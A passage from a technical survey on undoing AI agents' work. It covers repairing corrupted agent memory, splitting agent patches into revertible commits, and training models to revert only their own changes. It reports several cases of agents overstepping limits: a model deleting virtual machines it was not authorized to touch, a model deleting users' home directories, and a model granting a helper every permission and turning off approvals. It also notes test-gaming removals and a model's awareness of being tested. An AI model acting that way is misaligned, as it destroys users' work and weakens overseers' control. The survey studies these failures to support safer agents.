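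Following derivations accounted for part of the advantage, since task success fell by about 11 percentage points without it. Revoking every descendant regardless of type did just as well on every success score in these tests, but it lost the record of which actions still needed compensation.

Software also checked about 5.5 million possible states of a small version of MemTX, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions, and found none in which a repair left a recorded descendant active. This guarantee doesn't extend to rebuilding what was withdrawn. In two harder test cases with long chains of derived records, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but nothing rebuilt the final belief in the time allowed.

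### Sparing work that has other support

A record derived from a false note can still be right if the agent also had good evidence for it. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a repair method that checks for such evidence before discarding anything. The method starts after an agent has given a wrong answer and someone has identified the faulty memories.

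1. The system builds a graph from the agent's log. It links each claim, plan, tool call, answer and memory change to whatever the agent used to produce it.
2. It finds the step that wrote the faulty memory and marks everything that depends on that step. It does not mark a step merely because it came later.
3. It checks whether each marked item has independent support, and keeps those that do.
4. It deletes the faulty memories and invalidates the unsupported steps. It quarantines an unsupported derived memory only if the memory repeats a detail, such as a price or a date, that came from the fault.
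5. It replays the invalid steps that could affect the final answer, and always writes a new answer. It also replays the step that wrote the faulty memory, to produce a correct replacement.

For the third step, let *F* be the faulty memories, *A* the marked items, *U* the user's requests and *E*(*v*) the direct evidence for a claim, plan, answer or memory change *v*. Then *v* has independent support if

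*E*(*v*) contains at least one item outside *F* ∪ *A* ∪ *U*.

The rule excludes user requests because a request causes a step without confirming its result. It also prevents two marked items from counting as support for each other. Each tool call gets the same verdict as the plan behind it. If the agent derived a memory from other memories, the system may look further back, where a user's statement counts as a trusted source.

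In one test case, which resembles the shop, an agent had to find the cheapest seller of a product. A faulty memory gave Store C's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent chose Store B at $66.95. Deleting the memory did not fix the answer, because the agent had already used the wrong price in its comparison. When the method replayed the price lookup, the agent chose Store C. All six alternatives in the experiment failed this case.

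The main test used GPT-4o on 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. "Recurrence" in the table is the share of corrected answers that went wrong again when the researchers asked the same question in a fresh session with the repaired memory.

| Method | Answers corrected | Recurrence | Sound memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
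| Delete the memories used in affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Have a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow dependencies and check support | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but replay nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

The new method corrected the most answers, but more than a quarter of those errors came back, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the memory store is sound. The recurrence rate was 78.1% for stale memories, which an earlier update should have removed. Replaying nearly every step made errors much less likely to return, but took about four times as many model calls.

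The advantage also varied by model. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the new method corrected 73.3% of answers, compared with 74.0% for repair planned by a language model. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 66.0% and 61.3%. Each result comes from a single run.

Without the support check, the method corrected slightly more answers (88.0%), but it kept 98.6% of the sound memories and made more model calls. The check passed 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined, and the system quarantined none. Wang and colleagues showed that the method can delete known faults and redo the steps behind them, but they hardly tested whether it can remove contaminated summaries.

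### Which of the shop's tasks are affected?

One reason so many items pass is that a single sound source is enough, even when it supports only part of the decision. Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget. If the agent has good evidence for the destination, the whole plan stays, even if the budget came from a faulty memory.

In the shop, the agent took the number for each cost from the supplier's list and the currency from the note. The list is genuine, so it would count as independent support for a cost of $50, even though it gives no evidence that the currency is dollars. The table compares the published rule with a stricter one that requires evidence for the whole decision, and it assumes that the log includes every source shown.

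| Work | Evidence besides the note | One sound source is enough | Evidence must cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A: 195 uncorrected costs | The supplier's list | Keep | Replace |
| Task A: 5 corrected costs | The colleague's source, such as an invoice | Keep | Keep |
| Task B: 195 wrong shop prices and the emails | The shop's fixed margin | Keep | Recompute the prices, send corrections |
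| Task C: the shipping label | The customer's address | Keep | Keep |
| Task D: the stock order | The list and the budget | Keep | Recalculate, then change or cancel the order |

The error affects tasks A, B and D but not C. Under the published rule, the system would delete the note but could keep every wrong result that followed from it. The stricter rule classifies all five rows correctly, but a program cannot apply it by checking links alone, because it also requires judging whether the evidence establishes the currency as well as the number.

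The label repair passes under both rules. The address alone justifies the label, even if the log lists the note as something the agent saw during task C. The check can therefore remove a false dependency that a plain trace of what the agent read would leave in place.

Whether the 5 corrected costs stay depends on the log. As in a database, tracing reads may mark the corrections as descendants of the note. If the log shows that the new costs came from an invoice in dollars, the invoice supports them and they stay. If it shows only that the colleague told an agent to change them, they fail, because a user's request does not count as support for a step under the rule. If the colleague edited the cost table directly, the corrections may not be in the agent's log. Before changing each cost, the repair tool would then have to compare it with the value the agent wrote.

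The 5 shop prices based on these corrections are also right. However, if the trace has marked the corrections, the system cannot use them to confirm the prices, because one marked item does not count as evidence for another. Under the stricter rule, the system would recompute the 5 prices and get the same values, which wastes a little work but does no harm.

### Why the live context has to be replayed

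A running agent may still have the false information in its context after the store has been completely repaired. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, study how to remove it. They identify four places where it can remain: the conversation, the agent's summaries of earlier parts of the conversation, its plans, and the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. Their goal is for the agent to behave as if it had never seen the bad input.

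Suppose a session has *T* steps and the bad input arrives at step *τ*. The agent's state after step *t*, written *R<sub>t</sub>*, depends on its previous state and the new input *o<sub>t</sub>*:

*R<sub>t</sub>* = *F*(*R<sub>t−1</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*).

Yao and colleagues compare this session with an imaginary one that is identical except that the bad input never arrives. Their argument runs as follows:

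1. Before step *τ*, the two sessions have the same inputs and therefore the same states, so the system can keep everything up to that point.
2. At step *τ*, the model reads the bad input, which may affect the new state.
3. Each later step takes the entire previous state as its input, so the bad input may have influenced every one of them.
4. To clear a later step, someone would have to show that the model did not use the affected part of its context. This requires token-level attribution, a reliable account of which pieces of text influenced each piece of output. The argument assumes that nobody has one.
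5. The system can therefore certify only the states before step *τ*, and must rebuild all the others.

In the worst case, the system rebuilds *T* − *τ* + 1 steps, where *T* is the number of steps in the session and *τ* is the step at which the bad input arrived. If the bad input arrived at step 31 of a 40-step session, the system would rebuild 10 steps and keep 30.

The argument shows only that nobody can certify the later work as clean, not that all of it is wrong. The model also does not have to write everything again. If a tool result would have been the same without the bad input, the system can feed the recorded text back to the model, which is much faster than generating new text.

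To repair the error, the system uses the log to find where the bad input entered, cuts the cache back to just before that point, and replays the later inputs without the bad one. The replay only simulates tools with outside effects, so it does not send a second email.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 280 sessions from three sets of tasks, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the agent a task that required the forgotten information. For some methods, they then tried to get the agent to reveal it with six kinds of question, such as asking what it had been told to forget. The ranges cover the three sets of tasks.

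| Method | Leaked during the task | Leaked under any of the six questions | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 55 |
| Remove the source, keep summaries and plans | 39–94% | 73–97% | 200 |
| Restart from the beginning | 0% | 0% | 1,235 |
| Replay from the bad input | 0% | 0% | 133 |

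Deleting the memory record had no effect, because the running agent still had the information elsewhere. Even after the bad text was cut out of the cache, the information leaked in up to 93% of sessions, because the model had used it when processing the text that followed.

Comparing 133 tokens with 1,235 somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because a restart that reused the cache from before the bad input needed only 202. The further reduction from 202 to 133 came from keeping later turns that didn't depend on the bad input. These were about half of the later turns in this test, and the experiment's setup specified which ones they were. If all the later turns depend on the bad input, the method needs as many tokens as the cached restart.

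Another test checked whether a preference could still influence the agent without being mentioned. A user stated a preference against one of two similar providers and later withdrew it, and the agent then had to choose between them. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the memory record was deleted, the agent still avoided the provider every time, without giving the reason. After a replay, the rate was 32% again. A search for the wording of the preference would have found nothing in either case.

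In the shop, this method suits the second agent best, because the false note was one of its inputs. The system could return that agent to the point just before it read the note. The first agent made the mistake itself while reading a genuine price list. Removing the list would also remove the prices it needs, so someone would have to rewind the first agent to before the mistake and tell it the currency.

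By the argument above, the first agent's context during task C also needs rebuilding, because task C came later in the same session. The label can stay because it didn't depend on the error. The undo unit may therefore be larger for an agent's context, where it includes everything after the error, than for its outside work, where it includes only what depended on the error.

### Missing links, wrong links and outside actions

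MemTX and the method from Wang and colleagues can follow only recorded derivations. In one group of *MemTX* tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods failed every case with every model. When GPT-5.5 wrote the summary, it did not record where the information came from, so MemTX had no link to check. In the shop, an agent could similarly write "this supplier bills in dollars" in a new summary without citing the note.

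A false link would also discard sound work, as it would in SagaLLM's dependency graph. In the support check, a missing link can make bad evidence look independent. Suppose someone identifies the nine planted records in the store that filled with copies of a false figure, but the log does not connect the agent's copies to them. The check then counts each copy as an unaffected memory, and any one of them is enough for it to keep a wrong conclusion.

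Some products make even simple repairs difficult. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, reports that the memory framework Cognee does not expose the identifiers of new records through its public interface, so outside software cannot delete them one by one. Munirathinam proposes a common format for memory operations. Its provenance field helped most in recovering a corrupted store, but the format lets agents leave a record's source blank.

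None of the three methods can undo what an agent has done outside its own records. Wang and colleagues allow a replay to repeat a tool's side effects only if someone can reset or compensate for them. Yao and colleagues prove that their replay is exact only if no outside effect has become final since the bad input arrived. Sending the 40 emails breaks that condition. After a simulated replay of task B, the first agent's context could show that it had sent the correct prices, while the customers still had the wrong ones. The system would have to add a record of the real emails, or the agent would have no reason to send a correction.

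Ding and colleagues counted three kinds of rollback together, in 27 of 435 works. The three differ in how much they change outside the agent's records. Revoking the shop's note restores a stored fact, and cancelling the bookings of a failed trip compensates for a half-finished workflow. Getting the supplier to take back goods it has already shipped would reverse an effect on the outside world, and requires the supplier's agreement.

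## Splitting an agent's code changes into parts that can be reverted

Repairing a memory store means tracing an error's effects after they have spread. In a software project, an agent can make repair easier by recording its changes in units that someone can later remove. The usual unit is the Git commit, which works well for this only if good and bad changes are in separate commits.

### How Git reverts a commit

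Each Git commit stores a snapshot of the whole project and a link to its parent, the commit before it. Going back to the parent's snapshot to undo a commit would also discard all later work. Git's revert command instead adds a new commit that cancels that commit's changes and keeps the original in the history.

*Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (Glodny, 2025) explains that Git reverts a commit with a three-way merge of the commit, its parent and the current version. As in the tests by Waghmare and Sufi, the merge keeps later changes to other lines. If someone has since changed the same lines, Git stops and the user has to resolve the conflict. Because the merge doesn't account for what the lines mean, a revert without conflicts can still leave a program that doesn't run.

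To revert a commit that merged two branches, the user has to specify which branch counts as the main one. According to Git's manual, later merges will not bring the reverted changes back. If an agent then corrects one bad line on its branch and merges again, Git brings in the correction without the rest of the agent's work.

### Tangled changes

Suppose an agent adds a gift-wrapping option to a shop's website, notices a rounding error in the tax calculation, fixes it, and puts both changes in one commit. The shop later drops gift wrapping. Reverting the commit removes the option but brings back the tax error.

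A commit like this, which mixes work with different purposes, is called a tangled change, a term Herzig and Zeller introduced in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013). They classified more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects by hand and found that up to 15% of the bug fixes were tangled. They were concerned about the effect on software quality research. If a bug fix also tidies up other files, a program that counts bugs per file will count one against those files too. The tax example seems to contradict their claim that tangled changes cause no trouble in development itself.

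Coding agents probably make the problem worse, because they often deliver a whole session's work as one patch (a set of code changes). *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that agents' patches on a standard benchmark were twice as large as people's.

### RucTangle: splitting a patch so that every version loads

Jiang and colleagues built RucTangle, which divides a finished patch into smaller commits without changing the final code. Earlier tools also grouped changes by purpose, but did not check whether the program still worked after each commit.

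In their example, a patch makes three changes to a program that chooses where to store its data when it starts:

- Change A adjusts the logging level, which sets how much detail the program records about its own running.
- Change B replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list of available storage backends.
- Change C changes the default backend from "local" to "sqlite".

The program looks up the default in the list as soon as it loads, so the two must match.

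| Order of commits | What happens |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | After B, the default is "local" but the list contains only "sqlite", so loading fails |
| A, then C, then B | After C, the default is "sqlite" but the list contains only "local", so loading fails |
| A, then B and C together | The program loads after both commits |

B and C must therefore share a commit, while A can have its own. Each commit can then be reverted separately. Reverting A leaves the new backend in place, and reverting the other commit restores the old backend but keeps the logging change.

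RucTangle reaches such a grouping in stages:

1. An agent groups the changes by purpose, puts the groups in order and writes a message for each commit. It can split a change that serves several purposes, such as a new file with two features.
2. The software confirms that every change is in exactly one commit. It then applies the commits in order and checks that the code loads after each one. For Python projects, this means that the testing tool pytest can find and load the project's tests.
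3. If a check fails, the software tries a different order. If that doesn't help, an agent revises the grouping, up to twice.
4. If a version still fails to load, the software merges the commit that produced it with the next one, and continues merging until the code loads.

The last stage always produces a result if the finished patch loads, but in the worst case that result is the original single commit.

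Jiang and colleagues tested RucTangle on 131 patches that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 100 Python projects. They compared it with two simple rules and two existing tools, Armchr and Atomizer. The last column gives the average share of tests that passed at some point in the history and then failed after a later commit, counting only tests that pass in the finished code.

| Method | Average commits per patch | Histories with a version that fails to load | Tests that fail temporarily |
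|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 27.5% | 20.9% |
| One commit per block of changed lines | 29.7 | 37.4% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 6.5 | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 7.5 | 26.2% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 0% | 1.7% |

RucTangle gets 0% by design, since it keeps revising until every version loads. The 1.7% is stronger evidence of good grouping because RucTangle never checks whether tests pass. It also split all but one of the 131 patches into multiple commits, so it didn't get these results by leaving patches whole.

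### Does a split history help with repairs?

The second experiment used 453 patches from six models. Each patch had broken tests that used to pass. RucTangle split each patch into commits, and Git's "bisect" command then searched for the commit that broke the tests. Bisect tests a version near the middle of the history, discards the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeats. With eight commits it needs about three rounds, but it works only if the versions it picks can run.

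Two other models then tried to repair the code. A repair counted as successful if it fixed the broken tests without breaking others. With RucTangle's history and the bisect result, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3%, and Nemotron's rose from 30.8% to 36.0%. Histories from Armchr and Atomizer raised the rates less, to between 28.8% and 32.3%, but the models got no bisect result with those histories, so it's unclear how much of RucTangle's lead comes from better commits.

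Four more models each made one attempt at each of 150 patches. With RucTangle, two improved, one stayed at 61.3%, and one fell from 50.0% to 48.7%. All six models fixed the original failures more often with RucTangle, but five also broke other tests more often.

The commit messages could help or mislead. In one project, an agent had added a call that marked data as processed, but placed it too early, so the call erased the data before the program read it. In one repair attempt without the history, the repairing agent deleted the call and broke three other tests. In an attempt with the history, it used the message to work out why the call was there and moved it to after the data was read. In another project, the faulty commit had deleted necessary line breaks, and its message described them as redundant. In one attempt, the repairing agent found the deletion but kept returning to the message,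 and ran out of steps without changing anything.

These experiments test whether code loads and whether agents can repair it. None of them reverts a commit from the middle of a history, so they don't show that someone could remove one of RucTangle's commits and keep the rest.

### AtomicCommitBench: comparing an agent's commits with a developer's

*AtomicCommitBench*, a benchmark from July 2026, does include such a test. Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) collected 800 real runs of two to eight consecutive commits from 10 Python projects. Each run came from one developer, with no more than 48 hours between commits. They combined each run into a single patch and asked agents to divide it into commits again, without access to the project's history.

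They scored the results in three ways:

- Replay measures how often the commits apply in order without a conflict.
- Grouping compares the agent's commits with the developer's. It uses the adjusted Rand index, which checks, for each pair of changed blocks, whether both histories put the pair together or both keep it apart. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 is about what chance would produce.
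- Containment reverses each commit on its own in the finished code and reruns the tests that the patch had modified. The score is the share of the resulting test failures that appear when exactly one commit is missing.

If an agent splits one feature across two commits, removing either one breaks the feature's test, which lowers the containment score.

Replay was easy, with every method except random grouping scoring at least 0.988, including the rule of putting everything in one commit. Scores on the other measures varied more.

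| Who divided the patch | Grouping | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.459 | 0.917 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.425 | 0.871 |
| Rule: one commit per file | 0.340 | Not reported |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.306 | 0.827 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.288 | 0.780 |
| The original developers | Reference | 0.922 |

Two of the four agents did worse at grouping than a rule that uses only file names. Newer models may well do better. A low grouping score doesn't prove that a history is bad, because developers can reasonably divide the same work in different ways.

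Files are a poor guide to the purpose of a change. In 35.4% of the runs, at least one file contained changes from different commits, so restoring whole files, as many checkpoint tools do, could not have separated those changes. And 59.5% of the developers' commits covered two or more files. The agents typically erred by grouping together unrelated changes from the same file, and by attaching a test or helper function to the nearest edit instead of the feature it supported. A tool that flagged dependencies and likely mix-ups raised MiniMax's grouping score to 0.381 and Kimi's to 0.337, but made no real difference to the two stronger agents.

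Containment is the closest measure here to what undo requires, but Lin and colleagues could calculate it for only 151 of the 800 runs. It covers only tests that the patch modified, so it would miss damage to an older feature. It doesn't separate unwanted failures from expected ones, such as a feature's own test failing when that feature is removed. It also gives a perfect score to a single commit containing everything, since all the failures appear under that one commit.

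### Running in order and surviving a removal

RucTangle and the containment test check different properties. In a history of *k* commits, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>k</sub>*, *V<sub>i</sub>* is the code after the first *i* commits.

- The history has forward runnability if *V*<sub>1</sub>, *V*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *V<sub>k</sub>* all run.
- It has independent revertibility if *V<sub>k</sub>* still runs after someone reverts any one commit *c<sub>j</sub>* and keeps the others.

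Forward runnability does not guarantee independent revertibility. Suppose an agent makes three commits to a shop's website:

1. It adds a function that calculates shipping costs, in a new file.
2. It corrects a spelling mistake on the help page.
3. It makes the checkout page import the function and show the shipping cost.

| Version | Commits it contains | Does the website load? |
|---|---|---|
| After commit 1 | 1 | Yes |
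| After commit 2 | 1, 2 | Yes |
| After commit 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| Final version with commit 1 reverted | 2, 3 | No, the checkout page imports a missing function |
| Final version with commit 2 reverted | 1, 3 | Yes |
| Final version with commit 3 reverted | 1, 2 | Yes, with an unused function |

This history would pass RucTangle's check. Git would also revert commit 1 without reporting a conflict, because commit 3 edited a different file. The failure would appear only when someone loaded the website.

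Among single reverts, checking in order covers only the revert of the last commit, which gives *V*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, a version the check has already loaded. With eight commits, a tool would have to build and check seven more versions to cover the other single reverts. Eight commits can be kept or removed in 256 combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

Developers often want the code to work after each patch but don't need every patch to be independent of the others. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches*, each patch in a series should leave a kernel that builds and runs, even if someone applies only part of the series, partly because bisect may stop at any point. But *Submitting patches*, in the same documentation, allows a patch to depend on an earlier one if its description mentions this.

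The agent could combine commits 1 and 3 so that the remaining two commits could be reverted independently. But this would make the undo unit larger. If the shop later wanted to hide the shipping cost at checkout but use the function elsewhere, a revert would remove both. Or the agent could keep the commits separate and record that commit 3 needs commit 1. Someone could then revert commit 3 alone, and would know to revert it before removing commit 1.

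Checking that the code still loads is also a weak test of whether a removal is safe. Undoing only the first task in the Django project would have left code that loaded and ran, but its debugging output would have wrongly shown signals as carrying no information.

### When later work has changed the code

A commit that is safe to revert when it is made may not be a month later, because other people have written code that depends on it or have changed the same lines. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Change2Task*, provide some evidence of how common this is. To create exercises for coding agents, they tried to remove old bug fixes from up-to-date code. A removal counted only if it was similar in size to the original fix, the tests for the bug failed without the fix and passed again once it was restored, and tests of nearby behavior passed throughout.

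Reversing the original patch met these conditions for 81 of 621 bug fixes (13.0%). A method that also looked for code that had moved, and let an agent rewrite the removal up to four times, succeeded for 500 (80.5%). The 13.0% doesn't measure how often Git's revert command succeeds, because that command uses a merge and doesn't have to pass all these checks. But it suggests that undoing an old change often means writing new code.

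Agents can make mistakes in that new code. *Change2Task* tested nearby behavior, but a simpler check can accept a broken removal. *Skill Issue* (2026) describes a similar system in which a language model removed old changes, and the software accepted a removal if it made a test fail. In one set of 280 tasks, a later check rejected 56. In 36 of those, the model had deleted an import that the remaining code still needed, so the program no longer compiled. This made the test fail, so the software accepted the removal. In 26, the model had removed the only call to a function but left the function behind. Six tasks had both faults.

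## Training a model to undo only its own work

Separate Git commits make an agent's changes easier to remove, but the agent still has to identify which changes are its own. Users often edit a project while an agent is working in it, and both may have uncommitted changes. Since February 2026, OpenAI has described how it trains its models to tell their own changes from the user's.

### Rewarding a model for leaving a user's edits alone

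In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call one complete attempt a rollout. For a coding agent, the score might depend on whether the finished code passes its tests.

Training a model alone in a project does little to encourage care with unexpected changes. If a file differs from the model's record of its edits, the cause is probably the model's own mistake, and restoring the file does no harm. In real use, the difference may be an hour of somebody's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they came across a user's edits. Ordinary requests can also put a user's work at risk. If a user asks an agent to "reset the branch", it might run a Git command that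 discards all uncommitted changes, including the user's.

To train GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the rollouts, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. Suppose the agent is renaming a function and the simulated user adds a line to the same file. The agent loses the reward if it resolves the conflict by restoring its own last version of the file, but keeps it if it works around the new line. Over many rollouts, the model can learn not to revert text it didn't write. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

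A model can earn this reward by never reverting anything, so it gets no practice at removing its own changes when a user asks, which selective undo also requires.

### How OpenAI measures selective reversion

OpenAI has one test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids accidental destruction while it works. A separate, harder test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), uses long rollouts to measure whether the model can revert its own operations and leave the user's work intact. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to do this, with simulated user work that was "implicit", which presumably means that nothing labeled it as the user's.

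OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for four models. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at leaving the user's edits alone while it worked, but worse on both measures of reversion. Rewarding it for not reverting those edits evidently did not teach it to tell them apart from its own when it had to undo something.

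OpenAI does not define the two reversion scores precisely, but "user work preserved" is most naturally read as the share of tests in which the user's changes survived, and "perfect reversion" as the share in which the model also removed all of its own changes. If so, GPT-5.4 finished the cleanup in about 34% of the tests in which it preserved the user's work (0.18 ÷ 0.53), and GPT-5.5 did so in about 91% (0.52 ÷ 0.57). Most of GPT-5.5's improvement would then come from more thorough cleanup. It still damaged the user's work in 43% of tests, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so such damage is probably much rarer in everyday use.

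### GPT-5.6 and the deleted home directories

OpenAI changed the first test for GPT-5.6, a family of three models from July 2026: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the test now places user changes where the agent is likely to overwrite them. A second score counts a run as a success only if the agent preserves those changes and completes the task correctly.

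| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The combined score is more informative, because an agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without needing those instructions. OpenAI did not publish a new perfect-reversion score with these results.

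OpenAI also found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although such cases remained rare. In one case, an employee authorized Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. OpenAI attributes such behavior partly to the model's greater persistence and partly to a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

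After the release, two developers complained publicly that GPT-5.6 had permanently deleted their files. The Decoder reported that OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of such cases, in which users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox. The model had tried to change $HOME, the setting that stores the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory, but deleted the home directory instead. OpenAI called this an honest mistake that should not happen even with full access. It said it would add safeguards, steer users toward safer permission settings and publish an analysis of what went wrong.

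Training a model to respect other people's edits would probably not have prevented these deletions, because the model seems to have been trying to work with a temporary directory of its own. An agent trained to delete only its own files can still be wrong about which files those are. As with the PocketOS database, limiting what the agent has permission to delete is more reliable.

### What OpenAI reports for Astra

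OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers destructive actions as part of a broader test in realistic workplace applications. The tasks have ambiguous instructions and resources that are easy to confuse, but each can be done safely. Without further instructions, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. Under the policy users get by default, which tells the model when to ask for approval, neither model took any. The test can therefore no longer show which model is less destructive in normal use.

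OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 past internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing tests and merge the fixes when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the company's chat, code and task systems, and turned off the requirement to approve each action. Reverting one of the helper's fixes later would leave those permissions in place.

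These results have limits. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that the task might be a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI also warns that a test without failures does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere. Its safety and alignment results for Astra omit perfect reversion, so they don't show whether Astra is better than GPT-5.5 at removing only its own work.

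According to Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), OpenAI decided later in September not to release its next Astra model because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Work outside the task is also harder to undo, because the user may not know it exists. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, so the September results no longer describe its newest model.

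### Earlier attempts to learn what is reversible

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs have a related problem. A robot that learns by trial and error needs to be returned to its starting position after each attempt, usually by a person. In Leave No Trace (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues had the robot learn one behavior that does the task and another that returns everything to the start.

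Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) had agents estimate reversibility from the order of events. Across many recorded runs, their method measures how often situation *s*′ comes after situation *s*, as a share of all the times that both appear. If a broken vase always comes after a whole one, the share is close to 1 and the change is probably irreversible. If a door is open before it is closed about as often as after, the share is close to 0.5 and the change is probably reversible.

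Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, added an actual undo. For each action *a* in situation *s*, their agent keeps an estimate *Φ*(*s*, *a*) of the chance that it will be back in *s* within a set number of steps. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward *r* for actions that are hard to reverse:

*r*′ = *r* − *λ*(1 − *Φ*(*s*, *a*)),

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The agent also predicts the total reward it will get after each action. If an action turns out to be at least three times as bad as predicted, the software puts the agent back where it was.

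They tested this in two small games. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off a cliff. If the agent expects a total of −10 and takes an ordinary step, its new estimate is about −11 and it continues. If it steps off the cliff, the estimate falls well below −30, and the software undoes the step. In Taxi, the agent drives a passenger across a 5-by-5 grid and loses 10 points for picking up or dropping off in the wrong place. The table shows averages over 100,000 rounds.

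| Result per round | Ordinary learning | Penalty only | Rollback only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking: points | −399.8 | −427.5 | −174.9 | −179.8 |
| CliffWalking: falls | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Taxi: points | −1,652.9 | −1,686.1 | −551.8 | −567.1 |
| Taxi: illegal actions | 110.2 | 111.8 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The penalty for irreversible actions made the agent slightly worse at both games, so the whole benefit came from the rollback. The Taxi agent doesn't seem to have learned to avoid illegal actions either. With the full method, the software took back 111.5 moves per round, about the number of illegal actions per round in ordinary learning. The gain of 1,086 points is also close to the 1,100 points that 110 penalties of 10 points would subtract. The experiment shows how useful a perfect undo is, which a real agent rarely has.

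*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested what happens without one. The benchmark has eight kinds of simulated robot task and a setting, *ρ*, that runs from 0, where the robot can recover from almost any mistake, to 1, where the trap is largest. In one task, the trap is an area that the robot has to get past, which pulls it in with more force than its motors can overcome.

As *ρ* increased, agents that trained without outside resets became permanently trapped more often, whether they used ordinary learning, Leave No Trace or *Learning to Undo*. Agents that were regularly reset to the start kept learning. When the researchers weakened the pull enough for robots to escape and changed nothing else, no agents ended up trapped, so the cause was irreversibility rather than a harder route.

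Even a small risk adds up. If every step has at least a probability *ε* of trapping the agent, its chance of still being free after *n* steps is at most

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With a risk of 1% per step, that is about 37% after 100 steps.

Shaik and Venkataraman also built a "shield" that predicts whether the robot will be able to get back, and takes control if the chance is too low. In the task with the pull, it reduced the share of trapped robots from 63% to 0% at *ρ* = 0.25, but only from 89% to 88% at *ρ* = 0.75. In another task, a robot arm had to stop a cube from sliding off a table. The shield predicted the falls accurately, but the arm couldn't reach around the cube to block it, so at *ρ* = 0.8 the cube fell about 95% of the time with or without the shield. Similarly, knowing that an email is irreversible helps an agent only before it sends the email.

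All of this work is about whether a change can be reversed, not who made it. OpenAI's training does deal with who made the change, but the company doesn't describe teaching its models to plan for a later undo.

### An illustrative training exercise

The following exercise combines the two. It is an illustration, not a published method.

1. An agent completes four tasks on a shop's website in one session. The tasks share some files, and software checks that each one works.
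2. Meanwhile, a simulated colleague edits the same project. Nothing labels these edits as the colleague's.
3. The software picks one task at random. It asks the agent to remove that task and list anything it could not undo.
4. Hidden tests score the result.

The agent doesn't know which of the four tasks it will have to remove, so it does best by keeping all of them easy to remove. It might make separate commits, like those RucTangle produces, or keep notes on what each task uses.

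The score is

*score* = *G* × *K* × *E* × *H*.

- *G* is the share of checks confirming that the removed task is gone.
- *K* is the share of the other tasks' tests that still pass.
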